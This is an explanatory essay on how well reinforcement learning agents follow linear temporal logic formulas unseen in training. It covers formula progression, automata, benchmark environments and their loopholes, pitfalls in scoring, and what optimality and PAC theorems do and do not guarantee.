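# How well reinforcement learning agents follow temporal logic formulas they were not trained on

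## What it means to follow a formula never seen in training

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a grid on a screen, a simulated robot, sometimes a real one) and receives numerical rewards. Training adjusts its policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, so that it collects more reward. Usually the reward represents one fixed task, and a second task requires another round of training. Since about 2020, several groups have instead trained a single policy that takes the task as an input, written as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL is a formal language for statements about what must happen over time, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 to reason about computer programs. A user could give such an agent a new formula, and the agent would carry it out zero-shot, meaning without further training.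 How well existing agents do this depends a good deal on what counts as a new formula.

### One formula, read aloud

Take a robot on a walled floor with coloured circular zones, and the task "reach green while avoiding yellow, then reach blue". (ZoneEnv, a common test environment, looks like this; its usual companion, LetterWorld, is a grid of letters.) In LTL the task becomes

$$\neg \text{yellow} \;\mathsf{U}\; (\text{green} \wedge \mathsf{F}\, \text{blue})$$

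The colour words are atomic propositions, basic facts that are true or false at each moment. For example, "green" is true exactly while the robot is in a green zone. The sign ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", U means "until" and F means "eventually". A formula φ U ψ holds if ψ comes true at some moment and φ is true at every moment before that one. So the robot must at some point be in green, must have stayed out of yellow until then, and must be in blue at that moment or later. LTL has two other common operators, G for "always" and X for "next". Of these four temporal operators, only "next" and "until" are basic, as Jackermeier and Abate (2024) explain in *DeepLTL*. F φ abbreviates "true until φ", and G φ abbreviates "not eventually not φ".

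The formula is more precise than the English sentence. It forbids yellow only until the robot reaches green, so the robot may drive through yellow on the way to blue. Visiting blue before green neither violates the formula nor counts toward satisfying it. Forbidding yellow all the way to blue would require ¬yellow U (green ∧ (¬yellow U blue)). An agent that avoids yellow throughout as it goes to green and then blue would satisfy both formulas, so success on both is weak evidence that it can tell them apart.

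A labelling function connects the formula to the environment by mapping each state to the set of propositions that are true in it. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a collection of event detectors. As the robot moves, the labelling function produces a sequence of these sets, called the trace, such as nothing, nothing, {green}, nothing, {yellow}, {blue}. The trace alone determines whether the robot satisfied the formula, and this one satisfies it. Nearly all the studies assume that the labelling function is given and makes no errors. *LTL2Action* lists learning one as an open question.

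### The reward, and what remains of the task

Whether a trace satisfies a formula depends only on the trace, so a program can compute the reward without a human judge. Vaezipoor and colleagues give a reward of +1 as soon as the trace so far guarantees that the formula holds, −1 as soon as it rules that out, and 0 at every other step. The episode ends when the agent receives +1 or −1. In the running example, the robot receives −1 as soon as it enters yellow before green. Nothing it does later can undo the violation, which is why *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) treats an avoid clause, the part of a formula that forbids something, as a hard constraint. An episode that runs out of time earns a reward of 0, so evaluations commonly separate success, violation and timeout.

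Under this rule, the agent would get no useful signal from some formulas because they never become true or false after finitely many steps. For example, GF green ("visit green again and again forever") always remains in progress.

A second difficulty is that the robot's position alone does not determine the reward. Standing in blue gives a reward of 1 if the robot has already been in green and 0 if it has not. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms, however, assume that the current state contains everything that matters. Researchers supply the missing memory in two ways.

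One is formula progression, which rewrites the formula after each step so that only the unfinished part is left. Vaezipoor and colleagues took the procedure from earlier work by Bacchus and Kabanza. A proposition turns into "true" or "false" according to the current label σ, the rewriting passes straight through "not" and "and", and for "until" the rule is

$$\text{prog}(\sigma, \varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi) = \text{prog}(\sigma, \psi) \vee \big(\text{prog}(\sigma, \varphi) \wedge (\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi)\big)$$

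The formula φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds now if ψ holds now, or if φ holds now and φ U ψ holds at the next step. Similarly, F φ ("eventually φ") holds now if φ holds now or F φ holds at the next step.

Applied to the running example, the rule works out as follows. On bare floor "green" is false, so the part before the "or" is false; "not yellow" is true, so the part after it returns the original formula, and nothing has changed. In yellow both parts are false, the formula collapses to "false", and the agent receives −1. In green the first part yields F blue and the second again yields the original formula, which gives

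$$\mathsf{F}\,\text{blue} \;\vee\; \big(\neg \text{yellow} \;\mathsf{U}\; (\text{green} \wedge \mathsf{F}\, \text{blue})\big)$$

Any trace that satisfies the right-hand side also reaches blue eventually, so the whole expression is equivalent to F blue. Vaezipoor and colleagues simplify formulas this way after every step, using a logic tool called Spot. When the formula is F blue, entering the blue zone changes it to "true" and gives a reward of +1, while any other event, including yellow, leaves it unchanged. Adding the progressed formula to the state makes the reward depend only on the present, and Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that the best policy with this input performs as well as the best policy that remembers the whole history.

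The other memory device is an automaton, a finite-state machine equivalent to the formula, whose current state records progress. For the running example it has four states, which can be labeled "start", "green done", "failed" and "finished". From "start", green leads to "green done", yellow leads to "failed", and anything else leads back to "start". From "green done", only blue leads to another state, "finished". "Failed" and "finished" have no exits. (If green and blue zones overlapped, entering both at once would lead from "start" directly to "finished".) These states correspond one to one to the four formulas progression can produce here: the original, F blue, "false" and "true".

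Most of the methods use Büchi automata, which accept a trace if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often. For a task with an end, the loop on "finished" meets that condition trivially. For "alternate between green and blue for ever and never touch yellow", the automaton has to keep going round a cycle that includes an accepting state. Jackermeier and Abate use this to get round the limit of the ±1 rule, giving a reward of 1 at every visit to an accepting state.

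A formula-following agent therefore receives, besides its observation, either the progressed formula or something computed from the automaton state. The state's name alone is not enough. Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* that an agent with one fixed task can have a separate sub-policy for each automaton state, but an agent that must follow many formulas will encounter states from automata it has never seen. Several methods instead describe a state by the route from it to success. In the running example, the route from the start state is "reach green, avoid yellow", then "reach blue, avoid nothing". Each such pair is a reach-avoid subgoal. Jackermeier and Abate give the policy the sequence of pairs, while Guo and colleagues give it only the current one.

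### One policy, a new formula every episode

In the basic training set-up, a generator draws a formula φ at random at the start of each episode from a fixed distribution 𝒟, the training distribution. The agent acts until it satisfies the formula, breaks it or runs out of time, and the next episode brings another formula. One policy π serves them all. Jackermeier and colleagues write the goal as

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\varphi\sim\mathcal{D},\;\tau\sim\pi|\varphi}\big[\mathbb{1}[\tau\models\varphi]\big]$$

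which is to say: find the policy with the highest chance of producing a trajectory τ that satisfies the formula, averaged over the formulas in 𝒟. A formula that 𝒟 cannot produce has no weight in this average. How the agent behaves on such a formula is a by-product of how its network extrapolates, and the objective gives no reason to expect it to be good.

Some methods never train on whole formulas. Jackermeier and Abate train on reach-avoid sequences, and Guo and colleagues train on single subgoals drawn uniformly from all possible ones. Every formula is new to these agents at test time, but it may contain nothing new if all its subgoals occurred in training. So a claim about "unseen formulas" is hard to assess without knowing what the policy receives as input.

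### Five ways for a formula to be new

| What is new | An example, starting from the running formula |
|---|---|
| Only the particular draw | ¬blue U (yellow ∧ F green), where training used this shape with any colours |
| Length or depth | ¬yellow U (green ∧ F (blue ∧ F (magenta ∧ F green))), where training stopped at two steps |
| Number of conjuncts or alternatives | The running formula ∧ F magenta, or "green or magenta" in place of green |
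| Combination of known propositions | F (green ∧ blue), both at once, where training asked for each colour separately |
| Proposition or object | F orange, where training had no orange zones |

The mildest test uses new formulas drawn from the training distribution. *Logic-VLA* (2026), which conditions a robot-control model on signal temporal logic (a relative of LTL), aims for generalisation in this sense. The test rules out memorisation. One of the two formula families in *LTL2Action* contains more than 5 × 10³⁹ distinct tasks and the other more than 970 million, so nearly every draw is new to the agent. But the agent may still have learned regularities of the formula generator instead of the meaning of the operators.

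The other rows of the table cover out-of-distribution formulas, which the training process could not have produced. A formula gets longer with more depth (the number of steps nested inside one another) or more conjuncts (sub-tasks joined by "and" that the agent can pursue in parallel), but the two make the task harder in different ways. A single sequence of six different steps has seven stages of progress. Splitting those steps into two parallel sequences of three gives sixteen stages, because the agent can be at any of four stages in each sequence.

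Vaezipoor and colleagues found that an agent can do well on one kind of unseen formula and poorly on another. They scored agents by average total reward, which runs from −1 to +1. On tasks without avoid clauses, an agent that read the formula symbol by symbol through a recurrent network scored 1.0 on newly sampled tasks and 0.99 when the maximum number of conjuncts rose from 4 to 12, but only 0.29 when the maximum depth rose from 5 to 15. On tasks with avoid clauses, an agent that read the formula's syntax tree through a graph network scored 0.98 on newly sampled tasks and 0.98 at double the depth, but only 0.57 when the number of conjuncts rose from 2 to 3. In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) later tested five methods on LetterWorld, and all five had success rates 4 to 58 percentage points lower on out-of-distribution formulas than on in-distribution ones.

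How well an agent handles a new combination of propositions depends partly on how the input represents it. If the input encodes "green and blue at once" as a separate symbol, unrelated to "green" and "blue", the network can reuse little of what it learned from practising on the two colours. Jackermeier and colleagues write each step as a small Boolean formula so that what the agent has learned about each proposition can help with the conjunction.

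A new proposition is harder still. Vaezipoor and colleagues encode each proposition as a vector with a single 1 in its own slot. The slot for a colour absent from training was always 0, so the network learned nothing about that colour. They reported only preliminary experiments with other encodings. In 2026 *SpecRLBench* still listed adaptation to unseen propositions as an underexplored problem.

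### Systematic generalization

The idea behind these tests is older than deep learning. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They held that a mind that builds its thoughts from symbols with a combinatorial structure has this ability automatically, but that a neural network does not unless it implements such a symbol system.

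*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tests recurrent networks on SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump around right" that a network must translate into a sequence of actions. When a random fifth of the commands was held out from training, the best network got 99.8% of them right. When the networks trained on commands that needed at most 22 actions and were tested on commands that needed 24 to 48, the best score was 20.8%. In a third test, the networks learned "jump" only on its own, along with every composed command for the other verbs, and the best score on commands such as "jump twice" was 1.2%. The same test with "turn left" reached 90.3%, apparently because the action for "turn left" also appears in the answers to other training commands, which made the test commands less new to the networks.

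Lake and Baroni concede that these results could be read as a trivial reminder that training and test data should come from the same distribution, but they reply that people do extend learned rules to cases outside that distribution. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily measure strong generalization. In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up by Lake, Baroni and a colleague, networks had to recombine familiar words. They generalized considerably better, though according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the study still supported the conclusion that the networks do not learn compositionally.

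León, Shanahan and Belardinelli (2020), in *Systematic Generalisation of Temporal Tasks through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the question to agents that follow temporal-logic instructions. Their example is that a person who understands "get wood" and knows what iron is will understand "get iron". Formal languages suit this kind of study because every formula has one meaning, so a failure cannot be blamed on an ambiguous instruction. A generator can also produce millions of formulas and control exactly which depths, operators and propositions it leaves out. A program can check each trace, so nobody has to label instructions by hand or write a reward function for each one.

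Even with exact checking, a score can be misread, because an agent can earn reward on unseen instructions merely by moving efficiently and touching every object soon. To test for this, León and colleagues built maps with two objects, one rewarded and one penalised, and gave the agent an unseen instruction that was either reliable, pointing to the good object, or deceptive, pointing to the bad one. An agent that follows instructions should earn far more when the instruction is reliable. Of the networks they trained on six objects in a Minecraft-like grid, a standard design for Atari games had the highest average reward on unseen objects. But on the two-object maps it earned 3.89 with reliable instructions and 3.92 with deceptive ones, so it was ignoring the instruction.

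## Test environments, formula families and scores

León and colleagues detected the agent that ignored its instructions because they had built maps on which ignoring them reduced its reward. Most of the other evidence comes from a few simulated environments and formula types, and in some of these an agent can score well while ignoring part of the formula. How informative a score is therefore depends on the environment, the formulas and how the researchers computed it.

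### LetterWorld and ZoneEnv

Vaezipoor and colleagues introduced the version of LetterWorld that later studies use. It is a 7 × 7 grid with 12 letters, each on two squares. The letters are the propositions, so "a" is true while the agent is on a square with that letter. The agent moves one square at a time, sees the whole grid and has 75 steps. The letters are placed at random in each episode, so the agent cannot rely on memorised routes.

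Moving around is easy here, so an agent that fails usually has trouble with the formula rather than with steering. The grid is also small enough that Guo and colleagues, who built the *SpecRLBench* benchmark, could use Dijkstra's algorithm to compute the fewest possible moves and compare each agent's count with that. Every letter appears twice, and the nearest "a" may be far from any "b", so an agent that plans ahead finishes sooner.

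LetterWorld is a weak test of avoid clauses, at least in short formulas, because a forbidden letter covers only 2 of the 49 squares. An agent that ignores the forbidden letter and crosses five squares on the way to its goal will still miss that letter about 80% of the time. Over six such stages in a row, each with its own forbidden letter, it would avoid all six letters only about a quarter of the time, so long formulas test avoidance better. Two letters also cannot share a square, which rules out any formula that requires two propositions to be true at once.

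ZoneEnv, the second environment from Vaezipoor and colleagues, is a walled floor with eight circular zones, two in each of four colours. A simulated robot steers and accelerates, senses the zones by lidar (which measures distances) and has 1,000 steps. The zones and the robot start in random positions. The zones never overlap, so at most one proposition is true at a time, as in LetterWorld. An agent can fail by misreading the formula or by driving badly, for example by turning too late to avoid a yellow zone that the formula forbids. In the version that Jackermeier and colleagues use, touching a wall also ends the episode.

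ZoneEnv's four colours also allow few formulas. Vaezipoor and colleagues trained and tested on formulas that were single sequences of one or two steps, each with one colour to reach and one to avoid, and no colour could appear twice. Only 36 formulas meet these conditions, 12 with one step and 24 with two, so an agent would meet all of them within a few hundred episodes. The test therefore contained no new formulas, although Vaezipoor and colleagues interpret the results as further support for generalisation. The results do show that the method works for continuous control.

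Guo and colleagues have since added harder variants of both environments, including ones with a limited view of the letter grid, a four-legged robot, camera images instead of lidar, or moving zones that can temporarily overlap.

### ZoneEnv-NM and WarehouseEnv

In ordinary ZoneEnv, a myopic agent (one that attends only to the current subgoal) wastes steps but can usually still finish, because nothing it does makes a later subgoal impossible. Jackermeier and colleagues changed this in ZoneEnv-NM ("non-myopic"), where all green zones vanish for the rest of the episode when the robot first enters a purple zone. The task "visit purple and visit green, in any order" can therefore be completed only by visiting green first. GenZ-LTL, the agent from *One Subgoal at a Time* that sees only the current subgoal, succeeded on this task in 51% of episodes, about what choosing the order at random would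 give.

However, the environment contains only this one trap, which is the same in training and testing. The ZoneEnv-NM test list has eight tasks with an end, and each can be solved by visiting purple last or not at all, so a high score on that list could come from planning or from a habit of leaving purple until the end.

WarehouseEnv, from the same paper, tests combinations of propositions that are true at the same time. An agent moves around a floor with three fixed regions (A, B and a door), and picks up and drops crates and vases that lie in random places. The five propositions are carrying a crate, carrying a vase, and being in each of the regions. The agent can carry both objects into a region, which makes three propositions true at once. Up to 16 combinations are possible, compared with five in ZoneEnv (one colour or none). WarehouseEnv can therefore test whether an agent that has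 learned "crate" and "region A" separately can satisfy F (crate ∧ region A), which LetterWorld and ZoneEnv cannot. An earlier environment, FlatWorld, which Jackermeier and Abate used, also has overlapping propositions, but no objects to carry.

WarehouseEnv is less useful for comparing methods. GenZ-LTL performs well partly because of a hand-designed step that reduces the observation to the currently relevant zones, and that step does not work in the warehouse. Jackermeier and colleagues had to run a weaker variant of GenZ-LTL there, so a gap between the two methods in WarehouseEnv partly reflects the missing step.

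### The formula families

| Family | Example | How an episode can end |
|---|---|---|
| Partially ordered | F ((a ∨ b) ∧ F c) ∧ F (c ∧ F d) | Success or timeout |
| Avoidance | (¬a U (k ∧ (¬h U j))) ∧ (¬g U (l ∧ (¬f U i))) | Success, violation or timeout |
| Nested reach-only | F (a ∧ F (b ∧ F c)) | Success or timeout |
| Nested reach-avoid | ¬a U (b ∧ (¬c U d)) | Success, violation or timeout |
| Response | GF blue ∧ G (blue → F green) ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta) | Violation or time limit |
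| Recurrence | GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ G ¬(yellow ∨ magenta) | Violation or time limit |
| Persistence | FG yellow ∧ G ¬(green ∨ blue ∨ magenta) | Violation or time limit |

The partially ordered and avoidance tasks come from Vaezipoor and colleagues. A partially ordered task consists of one to four sequences that the agent can pursue in parallel. Each sequence has one to five steps, and a quarter of the steps offer a choice of two letters. This family has more than 5 × 10³⁹ tasks, and none contains a "not", so no action can break the formula. An agent that visited all the letters over and over would eventually satisfy any of these tasks, and the time limit is its only obstacle. To test how well such a strategy works, Vaezipoor and colleagues trained one agent that never received the formula.

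In training, an avoidance task has one or two parallel sequences of one to three steps, and each step has its own forbidden letter. No letter may appear twice in any of the more than 970 million formulas. This rule guarantees that every task has a solution, but it also limits how large a test formula can be. Two sequences of three steps already use all 12 letters, six to reach and six to avoid. The out-of-distribution tests used one sequence of six steps and three sequences of two steps, each of which also uses exactly 12 letters. So when the graph-network agent's score fell from 0.98 to 0.57 on three conjuncts, the formulas were arranged differently but were no longer than the longest ones in training. The partially ordered test formulas were larger, with up to 60 steps compared with at most 20 in training.

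Later studies mostly use the nested families, which are single sequences of the same kind. The depth of these sequences is easy to vary, and Guo and colleagues also vary how many letters each step forbids.

The last three rows of the table are tasks that never end. Recurrence means visiting certain places repeatedly, forever, and persistence means eventually settling in one place and staying there. A response formula requires that every visit to one place be followed at some point by a visit to another. An agent can satisfy G (blue → F green) by never entering blue, so Guo and colleagues add GF blue, which requires endless visits to blue.

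Some published test formulas leave a similar loophole open. Jackermeier and colleagues include this one in ZoneEnv-NM:

$$\big((\text{green} \vee \text{red}) \rightarrow (\neg\text{yellow} \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{purple})\big) \;\mathsf{U}\; \text{yellow}$$

Under this formula, a robot that visits green or red before reaching yellow must then visit purple before yellow. A robot that drives to yellow without touching green or red succeeds as soon as it arrives. A formula's length is a poor guide to its difficulty, since the LTL2Action agent had a 91% success rate on this task and between 18% and 75% on the other seven tasks with an end in that environment.

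### Total reward and discounted return

The total reward that Vaezipoor and colleagues report is the average of their +1, −1 and 0 rewards over all episodes. If s, v and t are the shares of successes, violations and timeouts, the total reward R equals s − v. Since the shares add up to 1,

$$s = \frac{1 + R - t}{2}$$

The total reward R does not determine the success rate unless the timeout share t is also known. On avoidance tasks with three parallel sequences, the best total reward was 0.64, achieved by an agent with a pretrained graph network. That agent may have succeeded in 64% of episodes and timed out in the other 36%, or succeeded in 82% and violated the formula in the other 18%. Any success rate in between is also possible, and a user who cares about safety would judge the two extremes very differently. In the same test, an agent with a recurrent network scored 0.58, which fits success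 rates from 58% to 79%. The two ranges overlap, so the scores do not show which agent succeeded more often.

On tasks without avoid clauses this problem disappears, because v is always 0 and the total reward is simply the success rate.

The second score, discounted return, multiplies the reward by 0.94 for every step in LetterWorld and by 0.998 in ZoneEnv. In LetterWorld, a success after 10 steps earns 0.54 and a success after 40 steps earns 0.08. This rewards speed but does not resolve the ambiguity. The agent with a total reward of 0.64 had a discounted return of 0.18, and both extremes would give about that value if every episode that ended early did so after about 20 steps. The two scores can also rank agents differently. The recurrent agent with the lower total reward had the higher discounted return, 0.25.

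In the test on partially ordered tasks with sequences of 15 steps, the agents must have had more than the usual limit of 75 time steps, unless the discount factor was different. The recurrent agent's total reward was 0.29 and its discounted return was 0.0005. A success at the 75-step limit would be worth nearly 0.01, so a success rate of 29% should have produced a return of at least 0.0028. More time makes it easier to satisfy a formula that nothing can violate, so the graph-network agent's near-perfect score of 0.97 in the same test does not mean that it would have finished within the usual limit.

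### Success, violation and timeout rates, and steps

Later studies report the success rate directly. Guo and colleagues also report the violation rate and count the remaining episodes as timeouts, which separates the two kinds of failure. DeepLTL, Jackermeier and Abate's agent that receives a sequence of subgoals, succeeded on 70% of out-of-distribution episodes in LetterWorld and 71% in ZoneEnv. It broke the formula in 3% of episodes and ran out of time in 27% in LetterWorld, compared with 13% and 16% in ZoneEnv.

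Most studies also give the average number of steps to success. Researchers can compute this only over successful episodes, so an agent can look faster because it fails the hard ones. If 50 easy episodes take 5 steps each and 50 hard ones take 20, an agent that solves them all averages 12.5 steps, while an agent that solves only the easy ones at the same speed averages 5.

Average step counts can make an unreliable method look fast because they leave out failed episodes. On the in-distribution LetterWorld formulas of Guo and colleagues, LTL2Action had the lowest average of five methods, 6.46 steps, but succeeded only 59% of the time. GenZ-LTL averaged 6.82 steps and succeeded 98% of the time. Counting each failure as the full 75 steps would raise the averages to about 35 for LTL2Action and 8 for GenZ-LTL. On one FlatWorld formula, Jackermeier and Abate report 32 steps for LTL2Action and 44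 for their own DeepLTL, but those averages cover only 7% and 86% of episodes, respectively. For another formula, they list GCRL-LTL with a success rate of 0 and an average of 0.00 steps, which would be the best possible speed if taken literally. Guo and colleagues treat the number of steps as a secondary measure for this reason.

Tasks without an end have no success rate, since no finite episode can complete them. Researchers instead count visits to accepting states of the automaton, but the meaning of this count depends on the formula. In a persistence task, every step in the right zone counts as a visit, while in a recurrence task the agent gets one visit per completed round. Over 1,000 steps, Jackermeier and colleagues' agent averaged 646 visits on "settle in red for ever" and about 3 on "keep visiting red, green and yellow". Counts from different papers also aren't directly comparable.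 On a persistence task in ZoneEnv, Guo and colleagues report 8,042 visits for GenZ-LTL, which would be impossible in 1,000 steps.

Guo and colleagues average the visits only over episodes without a violation, so this score has the same weakness as the step count. On persistence tasks with a robot arm, GCRL-LTL averaged the most visits, 1.88 compared with 1.00 for GenZ-LTL, but it violated the formula in 18% of episodes, while GenZ-LTL never did.

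### Seeds, episodes and lists of formulas

| Study | Training runs (seeds) × test episodes | Test formulas | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaezipoor and colleagues | 30 × 100 | Random draws from a generator | Total reward, discounted return |
| Jackermeier and Abate | 5 × 500 | Fixed list; random draws for the learning curves | Success rate, steps |
| Guo and colleagues | 5 × 100 | Fixed list | Success and violation rates, steps, accepting visits |
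| Jackermeier and colleagues | 10 × 512 | Fixed list; random nested formulas up to depth 12 | Success rate, steps, accepting visits |

A seed is the number that starts the random processes of one training run, and runs with different seeds produce different agents. Extra episodes reduce the effect of chance when testing one agent, while extra seeds show how much results vary between training runs, which is often the bigger source of uncertainty. On one FlatWorld formula, LTL2Action had a mean success rate of 63% with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points across the five seeds of Jackermeier and Abate, so some runs must have learned the task and others almost nothing. Chance in testing contributes about 2 points of uncertainty with 500 episodes per agent, compared with about 22 points from chance in training with only five agents. The 30 seeds used by Vaezipoor and colleagues therefore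 do more to reduce uncertainty from training than the larger number of episodes in later work.

An average score over random formulas estimates how well an agent does on a typical formula from a generator that anyone can run again, but formulas with a rare and difficult shape hardly affect that average. With a fixed list, each formula gets its own score, as with the yellow shortcut above, but the lists are short and the researchers choose what goes on them. For example, Guo and colleagues represent the whole training distribution in LetterWorld with five formulas.

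All four studies place letters, zones or objects at random in each episode, in both training and testing. The agents therefore face out-of-distribution formulas only in the kind of environment they trained in, and the results do not show how well they follow new formulas in new kinds of environments.

### The perfect detector

All these scores depend on the usual assumption that the labelling function makes no errors. In Guo and colleagues' navigation tasks, the simulator checks the agent's position against the zone boundaries at each step and returns the true propositions. Jackermeier and colleagues also assume that the agent's designer knows in advance which combinations of propositions can occur, and they list their method's reliance on a ground-truth labelling function as a limitation.

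The assumption matters because the same function updates the agent's record of what remains to be done and determines whether the episode counts as a success. Take the running example, "reach green while avoiding yellow, then reach blue", and suppose that a faulty detector reports green while the robot is on bare floor. The remaining formula becomes F blue, the robot drives to blue without visiting green, and the episode is recorded as a success. A test that used the same detector for grading would miss the error. Measuring it would require an independent record of where the robot had been. A simulator can provide that record automatically, but on a real robot someone would have to collect it.

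## What theory guarantees about unseen formulas

The theorems about agents that follow formulas, like the experiments, assume a labelling function that makes no errors. Most of the theorems cover only the fixed class of formulas used in training, so they guarantee less about new formulas than words such as "optimal" and "provably correct" may suggest.

### Optimality with formula progression

Vaezipoor and colleagues start from a finite set Φ of formulas and a probability distribution over it. They define a decision problem in which each state pairs the environment's state with the formula that progression has left over. Φ may not contain all these leftover formulas, such as the F blue that remains of the running example. The formulas in the pairs therefore come from the progression closure of Φ, the smallest set that contains Φ and every formula progression can produce from it.

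According to the theorem, the best policy that sees only the current pair earns the same expected discounted return as the best policy that can use the whole history, for every formula in Φ and every starting state.

The proof uses Bacchus and Kabanza's result that a trace satisfies a formula from one moment on exactly if it satisfies the progressed formula from the next moment on. By induction, progressing the formula and checking whether it has become "true" or "false" gives the same reward at every step as checking the original formula against the whole history. The environment also responds to actions in the same way in both problems, so a policy for one can copy the actions of a policy for the other and earn the same return. The last step uses the standard fact that when a decision problem's state contains everything relevant to the future, some policy that looks only at the current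 state does at least as well as any policy with a memory.

The theorem therefore shows that an agent that sees the current state and the remaining formula has enough information to act optimally, but training may still fail to find the optimal policy. The theorem does not apply to formulas outside the closure. For example, suppose two policies act identically and optimally on formulas up to depth three, but one ignores avoid clauses in deeper formulas. If Φ stops at depth three, both policies are optimal. Adding the deeper formulas to Φ would make the policy that ignores avoid clauses suboptimal, but those formulas would then no longer be unseen.

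On long formulas, the trained network may lack information that the theorem assumes it has. The graph network of Vaezipoor and colleagues passes messages along the formula's syntax tree for eight rounds, so a symbol more than eight edges from the root has no effect on the output. Each nested step adds two edges, so only about the first four steps of a sequence can affect the output. Vaezipoor and colleagues saw no harm from this limit in their experiments. Progression probably helps, because it removes finished steps, bringing later ones closer to the root.

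"Optimal" also refers to discounted return, and the policy with the highest expected return does not always have the highest chance of success. Suppose an agent can take a detour that always satisfies the formula after 40 steps, or a short cut that after 10 steps satisfies it 60% of the time and breaks it otherwise. If the reward is 1 for satisfying the formula and −1 for breaking it, then with LetterWorld's discount factor of 0.94 the expected return is 0.94⁴⁰ ≈ 0.08 for the detour and (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.11 for the short cut. The optimal policy therefore takes the short cut and breaks the formula in 40% of episodes.

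Jackermeier and Abate give a bound on the chance of success itself. It applies under eventual discounting, a scheme from Voloshin and colleagues that discounts visits to accepting states of the automaton but not the steps between them, so that a detour costs nothing. If π* is the policy with the highest reward under this scheme, then

$$\sup_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\varphi\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\Pr(\pi\models\varphi)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\varphi\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\Pr(\pi^*\models\varphi)\big]\;\le\;2\log\!\big(\tfrac{1}{\gamma}\big)\,\sup_{\pi}O_\pi$$

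The left-hand side is the gap between the best possible average success rate and that of π*. On the right, O_π is the average number of accepting visits in episodes that fail. If this number is bounded, the gap closes as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Both averages are over the training distribution 𝒟, so formulas outside it again have no weight, and always failing on a formula that makes up a thousandth of 𝒟 lowers a policy's average success rate by at most 0.001. Jackermeier and Abate ultimately discount every step, because eventual discounting gives the agent no reason to hurry. They acknowledge that the resulting policy may not have the highest chance of success.

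### Learning conditioned on automata

Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that when agents receive the task as a finite automaton, the problem is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. This means that, with probability at least 1 − p, the learner acts more than ε worse than the optimum on at most N time steps, where N grows at most polynomially with the number of environment states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/p and 1/(1 − γ).

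The theorem covers automata that have at most n states and share a set of labels. Their final states ("accept" and "reject") must have no exits, which excludes tasks without an end. The class must also be closed under progression, meaning that following any path through an automaton and simplifying what remains yields another automaton in the class. The environment must have finitely many states, and the learning algorithm must already be PAC for ordinary problems with one fixed task.

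The proof pairs each of the |S| environment states with each of the |D| automata in the class, where |D| is finite. This gives an ordinary decision problem with |S| · |D| states, and the algorithm is PAC for that problem too. The proof does not rely on similarities between automata, and its bound allows for enough practice on all of them.

With ZoneEnv's five labels, there are about a million ways to fill in the transitions of a four-state automaton like the one for the running example. With ten states there are 10⁴⁰, although some of these describe the same task. In LetterWorld, the letters alone have about 10³⁴ possible arrangements. A bound that is polynomial in the product of such numbers is far too loose to describe any real training run. The theorem does not cover ZoneEnv itself because positions in ZoneEnv are continuous.

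According to a 2021 result by Yang, Littman and Carbin, cited by Yalcinkaya and colleagues, an agent can PAC-learn to maximise the undiscounted probability of satisfying a formula only if a fixed number of steps always settles whether the formula holds. "Eventually green" does not meet this condition, because green could still appear after any fixed number of steps. The theorem for automata avoids this obstacle by using discounted reward, which gives almost no weight to events in the distant future.

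A neural network cannot take an automaton as input directly, so an encoder first turns it into a vector, called an embedding. Yalcinkaya and colleagues call an encoder correct if, in every environment, the best policy given only embeddings performs as well as the best policy given the automata. An encoder is guaranteed to be correct if it gives two automata the same embedding exactly when they represent the same task.

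Training such an encoder involves running two automata side by side while another network picks labels that should make their rewards differ. The encoder learns to make the distance between the two embeddings reflect how far the rewards can diverge. For example, the running formula and the stricter version that forbids yellow all the way to blue need different embeddings, because the labels green and then yellow violate only the stricter version.

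The proof assumes that the encoder is large enough to distinguish every automaton in the class and that training maximizes its objective. Yalcinkaya and colleagues concede that their training algorithm usually reaches this maximum but is not guaranteed to. Even then, "correct" means only that different tasks have different embeddings. An encoder that gave each task an arbitrary serial number would meet this definition, but a policy could learn nothing about one task from another's serial number.

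Neither theorem covers automata outside the class, such as those with more than n states. Yalcinkaya and colleagues trained the encoder on automata with up to 10 states, then sampled others with 11 to 20 states and found no two embeddings within 10⁻⁸ of each other. This is a weak test because a network rarely maps different inputs to exactly the same output, and it does not show that a policy would act correctly on the new embeddings.

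### Splitting a formula into subgoals

The policy of Guo and colleagues receives only the current reach-avoid subgoal, so it never receives an unseen automaton as input. In LetterWorld, a subgoal consists of one of 12 letters to reach and any set of the other 11 to avoid, which gives 12 × 2¹¹ = 24,576 subgoals, far fewer than there are formulas. A longer formula only requires a longer sequence of these subgoals. If an agent completes every subgoal with probability at least p from every state it might have to start from, it completes a sequence of n subgoals with probability at least pⁿ.

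If an agent completes each subgoal with probability p, independently of the others, it completes n subgoals with probability pⁿ, so length has no effect only if p is 1. At p = 0.97, the agent completes 2 subgoals in 94% of episodes and 12 subgoals in only 69%. Completing 12 subgoals in 94% of episodes would require a p of about 0.995. A success rate that falls with length does not prove that the agent misreads long formulas, because an agent that understands them perfectly but sometimes fails a subgoal would show the same decline. A success rate well below pⁿ would suggest some other problem.

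Failures on different subgoals may not be independent. If the agent fails each of 12 subgoals in 3% of layouts, it completes all 12 in 97% of episodes when the failures all occur in the same layouts, and in 64% when they never coincide. The success rate can fall below 64% if the agent finishes one subgoal in a position from which the next is hard.

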